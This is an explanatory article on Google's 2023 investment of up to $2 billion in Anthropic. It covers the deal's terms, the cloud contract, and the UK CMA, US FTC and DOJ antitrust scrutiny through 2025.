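# Google's October 2023 commitment to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic

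## The October 2023 deal and its terms

On 27 October 2023 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models, confirmed that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion in it. Google already owned a stake in Anthropic, rented computing power to it, and competed with it through its own chatbot, then named Bard. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States later asked whether such an investor could influence Anthropic even without voting rights or a board seat.

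Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from news reports published that day, and only some of it came from the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson said Google had invested $500 million upfront and agreed to add $1.5 billion over time, as Hu and Mehta reported in *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic*. A spokesperson also confirmed the money took the form of a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares on agreed terms, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023). Google declined to comment. The rest, including everything about a large cloud contract alongside the investment, came from unnamed sources.

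The later $1.5 billion, which Google was to invest "over time," was spread over years. Court filings that reporters obtained in 2025 showed that Google still had $750 million, half of that sum, to pay in September of that year under the note agreed in 2023, according to The New York Times' *Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic*. Staged payments can give an investor leverage over a company if the investor is free to stop paying. The spokesperson said Google had "agreed" to add the money, which suggests an obligation, though the coverage in 2023 did not mention any conditions attached to it.

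### Anthropic and its trust

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, former executives of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with other people from that company. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the group had grown disillusioned with strategic and cultural shifts at OpenAI. They set Anthropic up as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a structure that lets its directors weigh stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

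That form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore also set up a trust, which it described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* a month before the Google deal. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which mainly lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the original schedule as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. Its board chose the first trustees, including Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trustees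 serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose their successors.

Investors kept some power under this design. Those who bought shares in Anthropic's Series C, the funding round of May 2023, or in later rounds would together elect one director. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained board seats. Holders of non-voting shares would ordinarily have no part in either decision. But once the Trust elected three of the five directors, even investors with votes could not choose most of the board, so Google gave up less by going without votes at Anthropic than it would have at an ordinary start-up.

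### From loan to shares

A convertible note begins as debt. Until it converts, the lender has a claim to repayment rather than shares. When the company next sells shares to investors, the loan becomes shares at that sale's price or at a negotiated discount. This lets the two sides postpone agreeing on what the company is worth, which would have been difficult for Anthropic in 2023. PitchBook, a data firm, had valued it at about $5 billion earlier in the year, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that it had since discussed a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, which some investors thought too high.

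Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that all $2 billion of notes convert at once, with no interest or discount, when Anthropic is worth $20 billion including the converted notes. Google's new shares would then make up 10% of the company. They would make up 6.7% at a valuation of $30 billion and 40% at $5 billion. With a 20% discount, the notes would convert into $2.5 billion worth of shares, or 12.5% of the company at the $20 billion valuation. Conversion also dilutes existing owners. Without the discount, someone who held 10% before a conversion at $20 billion would hold 9% afterward.

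Google paid in instalments, which complicated the conversion of its investment into shares. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which obtained the agreements, described a series of notes that convert only "in certain circumstances" (*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Notes that convert at different times can convert at different prices, so the $2 billion figure alone was not enough to calculate Google's eventual stake.

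The CMA also established that the notes convert into non-voting shares. Holders of these shares receive part of any dividends Anthropic pays and part of the proceeds if it is bought, and they can sell at a profit if the price rises. They generally can't vote on who sits on the board or on other matters put to stockholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated 17 November 2026 for its planned stock market listing, gives the non-voting Class N stock the same terms as the ordinary Class A stock in everything except voting and conversion. Class N stock has no votes unless the law requires one. It generally becomes voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party, so a buyer of Google's shares could vote them even though Google cannot.

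Google had no director on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer to its meetings, The New York Times reported from the court filings. A separate agreement, called a side letter, gave Google the right to consult Anthropic's management. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the side letter in 2024.

### The money before October

Google's first investment became public in February 2023, though reports differed on its size. The most widely repeated figure, from the Financial Times, was $300 million for roughly 10% of the company. The newspaper dated the deal to late 2022, according to ETCentric's *Google's Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023). *Google invests almost $400 mn in ChatGPT rival 'Anthropic'* (Alba and Bass, 2023) put the investment at almost $400 million, citing a person familiar with the deal. Both companies declined to comment.

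These numbers are rough. Paying $300 million for 10% implies a company worth $3 billion, but the press at the time reported a valuation of about $5 billion, at which $300 million would buy only 6%. Paying $400 million for the same 10% implies a value of $4 billion, close to the $4.1 billion at which Anthropic was reportedly raising money by May.

By October, Google's reported investment in Anthropic totaled $550 million. The increase probably came from the $450 million funding round of May 2023, which Google joined alongside Salesforce Ventures and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google will reportedly invest up to $2B in OpenAI competitor Anthropic* (2023). Google would have supplied $250 million of that round, more than half, if its first purchase was $300 million, or about $150 million, a third, if the purchase was closer to $400 million. Both figures are guesses, because the press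 reports do not break the round down by investor. Bloomberg placed the whole $550 million in 2023, while the Financial Times dated the first deal to late 2022. The earlier date seems right, since the CMA found that the companies signed the first version of the side letter in October 2022.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, uses a public total of $2.55 billion, which adds $550 million to the new $2 billion. Both figures came from one Wall Street Journal article, so the report's table does not independently confirm the total. The total includes money promised as well as money paid. If press reports were right, Google had paid about $1.05 billion by the end of October 2023.

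### The cloud contract

Google was Anthropic's supplier before the public knew it was an investor. The two had worked together since 2021, and on 3 February 2023 Anthropic (2023) announced it had chosen Google Cloud as its cloud provider. Anthropic would train and run its models on Google's clusters of GPUs, the graphics chips most AI developers use, and TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), Google's own AI chips. The announcement did not mention an investment. Alba and Bass's source said Google's first investment deal did not require Anthropic to spend the money on Google's cloud.

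The contract of autumn 2023 was far bigger. One person told Bloomberg that Anthropic had signed the multi-year contract before the financing and that it was worth more than the investment. In November a person with knowledge of the matter put it at more than $3 billion over four years, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Anthropic to Use Google Chips in Expanded Partnership* (2023). The companies confirmed the partnership but not the price. On 8 November they announced that Anthropic would be among the first to use a new chip, the TPU v5e, at scale for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The press release, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023), covers databases and security tools in some detail but does not mention the $2 billion.

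A year later, Google confirmed to the CMA that Anthropic had made a spending commitment. The regulator removed the amount and duration from its published decision at the companies' request, and the $3 billion figure still rests on unnamed sources. The supply was not exclusive, and it covered Nvidia chips as well as TPUs.

If that figure is correct, Anthropic owed Google an average of $750 million a year, more than the $500 million it received upfront. Over the full term, it would pay Google $1.50 for every dollar of the new investment. The contract also exceeds the $2.55 billion total by $450 million, so Google could in principle get all of its money back as cloud revenue and still own the notes or the shares.

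The stake still costs Google money, because Google has to buy or build the chips, house them and power them. If we assume, for illustration, that each dollar of computing costs Google 60 cents to supply, the contract leaves it with $1.2 billion against the $2 billion it invests, which reduces its exposure to $800 million. Anthropic received computing that it would have had to buy from somebody, and it could pay with money from Amazon or its customers as easily as with Google's.

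Reports conflict on whether Google made the investment conditional on the cloud contract. Bloomberg wrote that Google had committed the $2 billion "separately". *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, a newsletter article summarising the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says Anthropic agreed to use Google's cloud "in return for" the investment, but that wording may be the newsletter's own. The order of signing does not show whether the investment was conditional, since an investor can insist on a supply contract before releasing any cash. The CMA listed the notes and the computing supply as distinct elements of one partnership, and FTC staff later found documents suggesting that several of the companies they studied saw such deals as linked. The companies most probably negotiated two contracts, each with the other in mind, but no public document shows that one legally depended on the other.

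### Why both sides wanted it, and Amazon's deal

Few start-ups could pay for the computing power Anthropic needed. In an April 2024 interview that FTC staff cited, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. Google's full commitment would pay for about two models at that price. Amodei said the cost would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

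Anthropic also wanted more than one supplier. Amodei told Bloomberg in November 2023 that the company was taking a "multi-cloud" approach and would not tie itself exclusively to any provider. Based on the evidence it gathered, the CMA later took the view that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on a single company.

Google invested partly in response to Microsoft's backing of OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, and had announced $10 billion more in January 2023. A stake in Anthropic gave Google a share in one of OpenAI's strongest challengers. The cloud contract also gave Google a demanding customer for its TPU chips. Google rented the chips out through its cloud rather than selling them, so developers who built on them had to be Google Cloud customers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, saw the newest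 TPU as a selling point for the whole service.

On 25 September 2023, a month before the Google deal, Google's cloud computing rival Amazon announced a similarly structured investment in Anthropic of up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Meyer (2023) reported in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF* that Anthropic named Amazon's cloud unit its "primary cloud provider" for its most important work, including future models.

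| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum investment | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Paid at once, as a convertible note | $500 million | $1.25 billion |
| Remainder | $1.5 billion, agreed, over time | $2.75 billion, at Amazon's option until early 2024 |
| Source for these terms | Anthropic's spokesperson | Amazon's securities filing |
| Reported cloud commitment | At least $3 billion | At least $4 billion |
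| Cloud spending per dollar invested | $1.50 | $1.00 |

The table lists the publicly reported minimum commitments that FTC staff collected. By those figures, Google invested half as much as Amazon and secured three quarters as much cloud spending.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic seems to have bothered Google. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Google knew in the summer of 2023 that Anthropic was looking for money but was reluctant to commit a sum like Amazon's, and that some people inside Google were then surprised by how fully Anthropic adopted Amazon's cloud. Anthropic still ran mainly on its own servers and on computing rented from Google, but Amazon expected to take over most of the work. Kurian said in November that this did not bother him, because large companies always want several clouds.

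## Competition inquiries in Britain and the United States, 2024 to January 2025

The CMA learned of the side letter on 18 April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Google and Anthropic had signed the first version eighteen months earlier. They did not have to report it, because notifying the CMA is voluntary under UK merger law, as the law firm BCLP notes in *New year, new UK merger control thresholds*.

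The regulator was already worried about deals of this kind. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments between a few big technology companies and AI start-ups, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. From December 2023 it opened five merger inquiries into AI deals, which the law firm Linklaters lists in *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. Three concerned Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and the other two concerned Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

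The CMA invited comments on Google's partnership with Anthropic from 30 July to 13 August 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 24 October and announced on 19 November that the partnership did not qualify for investigation, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). Google and Anthropic had signed a new version of the side letter in August, but the CMA did not publish the changes.

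### When an investment counts as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". For that, two businesses must have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or control. In 2024, the test also required either that the acquired business had UK turnover above £70 million or that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. The CMA can refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation only within four months of the merger or of the day it is notified of the material facts, whichever is later.

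The Google case depended mainly on whether the companies had ceased to be distinct. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, which does not require a majority of votes. The CMA describes it as the ability to materially influence the target's policy, including its strategic direction and how it sets and achieves its commercial objectives. Because the test is whether an investor has this ability, the CMA could in principle find material influence even if the investor had not yet used it.

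Such influence usually comes from votes or board seats, but the CMA's guidance also covers supply contracts, consultancy and financial dependency. A lender might have such influence, for example, if it could threaten to withdraw a loan whenever the company adopted a policy the lender disliked. The guidance also covers cases where a company becomes less willing to pursue some strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor, which could happen without the investor asking for anything.

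Google's lack of votes also did not settle whether it had material influence over Anthropic. Earlier in 2024 the CMA had looked at Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer in which Microsoft would own less than 1%. It found no material influence, but it accepted that a computing or distribution contract could give a supplier such influence if it made the developer dependent on that supplier.

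### The reasoning on material influence

Google had no voting rights or board seat, so its formal position was weak. The CMA also checked for ties between Google and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked at Google or had ever worked there.

The side letter gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights could help an investor influence a company's commercial policy, but concluded that Google was unlikely to gain material influence from them alone, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in practice. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not base its strategy on how it would affect its investors' own businesses.

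The point about other investors is only moderately persuasive. If several shareholders can take their concerns to the chief executive, each probably has less influence than a single shareholder with private access would. But their interests can coincide. Google and Amazon both rent computing power to Anthropic and develop their own models, so both might not welcome a plan by Anthropic to build data centres. The CMA called the shared rights "not determinative". Its evidence about how Anthropic behaved is stronger, though it comes from a period with no publicly known dispute between Google and Anthropic.

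The CMA also considered whether Anthropic or its shareholders might follow Google's lead because Google knew the industry so well. It accepted that Google was strong at every stage of the AI supply chain, but noted that Amazon also had considerable expertise and status, and that the other shareholders were largely sophisticated investors or had technical expertise of their own. It found nothing in the internal documents it reviewed to suggest that anyone had given Google's views particular weight in strategic decisions.

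The CMA then asked whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing, customers or money. It found that Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider in 2023. Anthropic sold its models directly, through Amazon's Bedrock service and through Vertex AI, Google's platform for renting out AI models, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. The CMA added that having several suppliers does not rule out material influence, and that two suppliers could have it at the same time.

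The finding about Amazon does not fit well with press reports from autumn 2023 that Anthropic had yet to move most of its work to Amazon. The CMA obtained the figures from Anthropic but redacted each supplier's share, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic relied on Google when it accepted the $2 billion commitment.

The internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly technical and about carrying out the computing and distribution agreements. The agreements did not give Google influence over Anthropic's policy, for example by requiring Google's consent to a course of action. These are the strongest findings in the decision, because a veto would have appeared in the contracts and regular pressure from Google would probably have left traces in the documents. Documents are less likely to reveal a plan that Anthropic never proposed because it expected Google to object.

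### Size tests and later changes to the law

The partnership also failed the turnover test, since Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. The CMA considered whether the companies might meet the share of supply test instead, given that Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading models. It did not decide that question, or determine when the four-month period would have begun, because it had already found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

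The size thresholds changed six weeks after the decision. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million for deals completed after 1 January 2025, according to BCLP. Anthropic has grown so much since 2023 that it has probably passed the new threshold too.

Parliament also added a third way to meet the size requirement. The CMA can now review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a sufficient link to the country. Sidley Austin's *Antitrust/Competition Update* (2025) explains that the two companies' activities need not overlap. Google would probably meet the share and turnover thresholds through its position in internet search, so the CMA might no longer have to determine the combined share of Gemini and Claude. It would still have to show that Google and Anthropic had ceased to be distinct.

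The definition of material influence may also change. In January 2026 the UK government proposed replacing the CMA's illustrative list of factors with a closed one. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) argues that the existing tests have let the CMA intervene where companies could legitimately have expected it to have no jurisdiction. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* notes that the proposed lists are still broad and leave the CMA significant discretion. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government included a bill to clarify the CMA's jurisdiction tests in the King's Speech of May 2026. A closed list could limit searches like the one in the Google case, where the CMA looked for any "other possible sources of influence" after going through the familiar ones.

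### Why the decision was not a clearance

The CMA never assessed whether Google's partnership with Anthropic harmed competition, although some press reports said that it had cleared the partnership. The law firm Linklaters also uses the word loosely, listing the Mistral case as "cleared" on the ground that the CMA had no jurisdiction. The CMA did give a full clearance in the case of Microsoft and Inflection, another AI start-up. It found that it had jurisdiction, examined the effect on competition and found no concerns.

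The CMA also limited its conclusion to the partnership "in its current form" and to the information it had on 19 November 2024. New terms or a larger role for Google could therefore justify another review.

Outsiders can check little of the CMA's reasoning. At the companies' request, it withheld the size of Google's stake and the sums invested. It described three groups of rights in the side letter but published only part of the first, the right to consult and advise. It also blacked out one whole item in its analysis of shareholder influence and an agreement between the companies, apparently about Google's shareholding.

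Anthropic welcomed the outcome. A spokesperson said Anthropic was "an independent company" whose investors and partners did not reduce its freedom to work with others, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. The decision supports that statement with respect to material influence, but it did not address what Google could learn from the partnership or how easily Anthropic could leave it.

### The FTC's study

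In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about three partnerships: Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. It did so through a 6(b) study, a market study in which it can compel companies to supply information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how much influence each company had over its partner, what regular meetings they held, and whether the investor had board seats or other oversight rights. Staff published their report on 17 January 2025, based on documents the companies had provided up to September 2024.

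Staff had to aggregate or anonymise confidential material, so they attributed most findings to "at least one" partnership or to "multiple" partnerships. They named Google and Anthropic together mainly for facts already public, such as the size of the investment, the cloud commitment and Google's non-voting shares. But two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, with Google and Amazon, so any finding about more than one partnership must apply to at least one of those two, though not necessarily to Google's.

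The investors had significant equity and some rights to a share of the developers' revenue. In their documents, some companies treated a full takeover of the developer as a possibility, while others were less receptive to the idea. At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult or advise the developer, and the CMA's decision confirms that Google had such a right. At least one partnership also gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought such rights might let investors influence a developer, but found that investors had used them to varying degrees.

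Staff used the term "circular spending" for an arrangement in which a developer spends much of its investor's money on the investor's own cloud. This arrangement can reduce the investor's risk. One cloud provider wrote that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing equipment or use it internally. At least one provider had said publicly that a separate team made the investment decision. But one provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

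### Three areas to watch

In a final chapter on possible effects on competition, staff wrote that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers. A cloud provider that owns part of one developer might restrict what it rents to that developer's rivals. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. That is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that a partnership caused it.

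They also looked at how hard it would be for a developer to leave its investor's cloud. Spending commitments are one obstacle, and multiple partnerships also restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud providers. Anthropic must have accepted such a restriction from Google or Amazon, by the arithmetic above.

Technical obstacles add to the contractual ones. A developer that leaves Google's cloud loses access to TPUs and may have to rewrite software for other chips. Staff cited OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud as an example. Microsoft announced the partnership in July 2019, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later.

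The most detailed evidence concerned information sharing between partners. Multiple partnerships gave the investor access to some of the developer's core technology, which could include models, training methods or source code. At least one cloud provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. All three investors were developing competing models, and one noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat.

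This evidence shows that a large investor in this industry could obtain access to a developer's revenue figures or the right to train on its models' output by contract, without voting rights. It does not establish that Google saw Anthropic's revenue or trained on Claude's output.

### The partial dissent

All five FTC commissioners voted to let staff issue the report, but they disagreed about its chapter on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

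Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined that statement, and Ferguson joined hers. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the report's more detailed picture of the partnerships and suggested future work on whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech in consumer products.

The two commissioners' criticism of the chapter had some merit. Staff wrote that analyzing the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the scope of their report, and they hedged nearly every prediction. FTC chair Lina Khan was less cautious in the agency's press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Staff had written only that the partnerships could or might have these effects.

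Ferguson's dissent was about how far to extrapolate from the contracts, and he did not dispute the factual findings. He praised the insights from company documents and wrote that the FTC must ensure large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to blunt competition from them. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance was uncertain because the FTC's priorities appeared to be shifting under the Trump administration.

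### Why the agencies stressed different things

The two agencies looked at similar rights and did not contradict each other. The CMA had to decide whether Google could materially influence Anthropic's policy, and its inquiry would end if Google could not. FTC staff had no such threshold and could describe anything in the contracts that might matter to competition, including effects on companies outside the partnership.

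The two inquiries differed most clearly in how they treated technical contact between the companies. The CMA was reassured that Google and Anthropic talked mostly about engineering, since engineers carrying out a cloud contract are not setting Anthropic's strategy. FTC staff saw such contact as one way a cloud provider could learn how a competitor builds its models. Both readings are reasonable, because an investor can learn a competitor's methods without directing it, and the first test under UK merger law is whether the investor directs the company.

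On dependence, the CMA found that Anthropic had several alternatives, while FTC staff examined how difficult it would be for a developer to use them. A company with two cloud providers can make them compete for its additional computing purchases, but it must still spend the minimum it has promised each, and software written for one provider's chips may not run on the other's.

Neither agency established what Google did with the information it received. In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff listed open questions, including how cloud providers share information between their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams.

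## The Google search case and the proposal to make Google sell its stake, 2024 to 2026

On 20 November 2024, the US Department of Justice and a coalition of states asked a federal court in Washington to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The request was part of an antitrust case about internet search that the department had started three years before Google's $2 billion commitment. The day before the request, the CMA had announced that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation.

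The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and another 38 states and territories filed a similar suit two months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising, the ads that resemble ordinary search results. Google had paid billions of dollars to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. These contracts cut rivals off from users, and so from the queries and data they needed to improve. Mehta left the choice of remedies to a second phase of the case.

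### Why a search case reached AI investments

A US court that finds an unlawful monopoly can ban the conduct that maintained it, and can also try to restore competition and prevent the company from monopolising the same or related markets later. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) called AI products that answer users' questions "the most likely long-term path for a new generation of search competitors". The plaintiffs argued that if Google bought stakes in the companies that made these products, it could stifle that competition or weaken the companies' incentive to challenge Google.

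The proposed final judgment, which is the order the winning side asks the judge to impose, would have barred Google from holding or acquiring "any investment or interest" in a search rival, a search distributor or a "rival query-based AI product". The detailed terms, quoted by the law firm Mintz in *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), extended to "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product". Google would have had to disclose any such holdings, immediately stop using them to discourage competing products, and sell them within six months. It would also have needed government approval to collaborate with a potential competitor in search.

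Anthropic controls an AI product, Claude, so the ban would have applied to Google's stake. The phrase "any investment or interest" is broad enough to include non-voting shares and convertible notes. The ban on new investments could also have blocked money Google had already promised, including the $750 million it was due to pay Anthropic in September 2025. The approval rule might even have applied to the cloud contract if the government saw Anthropic as a potential entrant into search.

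Under the plaintiffs' proposal, Google's ownership of the stake was enough to require a sale. Unlike the CMA, the plaintiffs did not have to show that Google could influence Anthropic's policy.

### Anthropic's objection

Google said the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence", according to Mintz. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected to the proposal, arguing that Mehta had found exclusive contracts unlawful and that buying a stake in a company is not exclusive dealing.

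Mintz also quotes an unnamed AI company in which Google invests. That company was Anthropic. MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* attributes the same passage, about staying competitive "in the tight race at the AI frontier", to Anthropic. Anthropic asked on 14 February 2025 to take part in the remedy phase. It told the court that a "forced, expedited sale" could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money, and that the restrictions would give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini.

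Anthropic also said the proposal had "blindsided" it (MLex, *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told*, 2025). It pointed to Google's lack of votes and board seats, and said Google had no exclusive claim on Anthropic's technology. Google took no position on Anthropic's request.

The worry about a rushed sale was reasonable. Suppose Google owned 10% of a company worth $60 billion that was trying to raise $3 billion. Google would have six months to find buyers for $6 billion of shares, probably among the same investors the company was courting. Those investors would know that Google had to sell. If they could get its shares at a 20% discount, few would pay full price for new ones. But this is mainly an argument for a longer deadline. Anthropic would have kept the money Google had already paid, and a sale spread over several years would have lowered Anthropic's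 share price much less.

The argument about larger rivals is harder to answer. The plaintiffs wanted to protect AI companies from Google, but a sale that weakened Anthropic would have helped Google's Gemini.

The plaintiffs' concern also had some basis. Google could not vote to keep Anthropic out of search, but Anthropic needed a lot of money and computing power, and a company that hopes for another investment has a reason not to antagonise the investor. Anthropic's own filing lends this some support, because the more Anthropic would suffer from losing Google, the more leverage Google had. However, the plaintiffs gave no example of Google using a stake in this way when they explained the ban, and the CMA had found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google. On the public evidence, the case for a sale within six months was weak. A ban on further purchases, or a slower sale, would have addressed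 much of the concern with less harm to Anthropic.

The plaintiffs opposed Anthropic's request on 28 February. They accepted that it could file a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from a non-party, but objected to written testimony from Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. They said Anthropic had known since October that a forced separation was possible, and that too little time remained to question Brown or obtain documents, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention* (2025) reports that they also argued that Google adequately represented Anthropic's interests. This argument fit poorly with their view that AI companies were future rivals whose independence Google threatened.

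### From a forced sale to advance notice

A week later, on 7 March 2025, the plaintiffs dropped the demand. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) attributes the change to evidence gathered before the remedies hearing, which indicated that a ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The plaintiffs did not describe the evidence or say what the consequences might be. They still worried that Google could use its "sizable capital" to gain influence over AI companies.

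Mintz saw the reversal as the first concrete sign that the Trump administration's Department of Justice would scrutinise AI less closely than its predecessor. The change of administration may well have mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the department still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and 38 state attorneys general backed the revised proposal. Anthropic's filing may also have contributed, since it had warned the court of this kind of unintended harm three weeks earlier.

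The plaintiffs now asked for prior notification, a duty to tell the authorities about an investment before making it. Google would have had to give notice before it

- acquired any interest in a company that competed with it in search or controlled a generative AI product, including by making a loan;
- entered a new joint venture, partnership or collaboration with such a company; or
- expanded an existing one.

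Google would have had to file at least 30 days before an acquisition, name the people who negotiated the deal, and hand over all management or strategic plans that discussed it. If the government asked for more information within those 30 days, Google would have had to wait another 30 days after supplying it. If the request came on the last day and Google took two months to gather the documents, the deal would have been delayed by about four months. To stop a deal, the plaintiffs would still have had to challenge it under existing law.

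Large US mergers already require a similar filing under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, and the new duty would have covered deals outside that act. The act applies to purchases of voting securities and assets, so an investor can often lend money to a company or buy non-voting shares without filing. Google had invested in Anthropic in both ways.

Google could therefore have kept its existing stake but would have had to report any further investment in Anthropic. A larger cloud contract might also have counted as expanding a partnership.

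Anthropic still objected, telling the court on 14 March that notification would "significantly delay any future Google investment" and give its competitors an unfair advantage, according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention in US DOJ's Google search case still needed, company says* (2025). The plaintiffs replied that Anthropic had only a "highly speculative and generalized hope" of more money from Google, as MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025) reports.

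Mehta denied Anthropic's request to intervene on 3 April. According to MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025), he wrote that neither company had indicated that Google wished to invest again, so the harm Anthropic feared might "never come to pass". Google later invested more in Anthropic.

Anthropic instead made its case in a friend-of-the-court brief, which two technology industry groups joined. Godoy (2025) reports in *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* that the brief called advance notice a "significant disincentive" to investing in smaller AI companies and said it would probably deter Google from doing so altogether. Anthropic also argued that without Google's partnerships and investments, only the largest technology companies would dominate the most advanced AI, according to Godoy.

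Anthropic probably overstated how much notification would deter Google. Companies of Google's size routinely file merger notices, and a month's wait is short compared with an investment paid over several years. The claim about delay is more convincing, because Amazon would not have had to wait and an AI developer may need to close a funding round quickly.

### What Mehta decided

Mehta rejected the notification requirement on 2 September 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) says the requirement "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct". According to ITIF's *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), he did not think it was enough that the practices the plaintiffs wanted to restrain "could" prove anticompetitive in the future.

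He also refused to make Google sell Chrome, because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints. If the plaintiffs had still been asking for a forced sale of the Anthropic stake, he would probably have refused that for the same reason. Google had broken the law through its contracts with companies that distribute search engines, and its investment in Anthropic played no part in that.

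AI nevertheless shaped much of the ruling. Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but it was central to the first witness's testimony at the remedies hearing. Mehta named Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity as chatbots that people used to find information they would once have looked for with a search engine. That supports the plaintiffs' view of Anthropic as a potential rival to Google in search, although he added that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines.

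Mehta also found the generative AI field "highly competitive", with new entrants and access to billions of dollars of capital, according to the California Lawyers Association. This finding weakens the case for policing Google's investments, because an AI company with other sources of money depends less on any one investor. But Google supplied some of that capital, and Anthropic had argued that it would struggle to compete if Google had to sell its stake.

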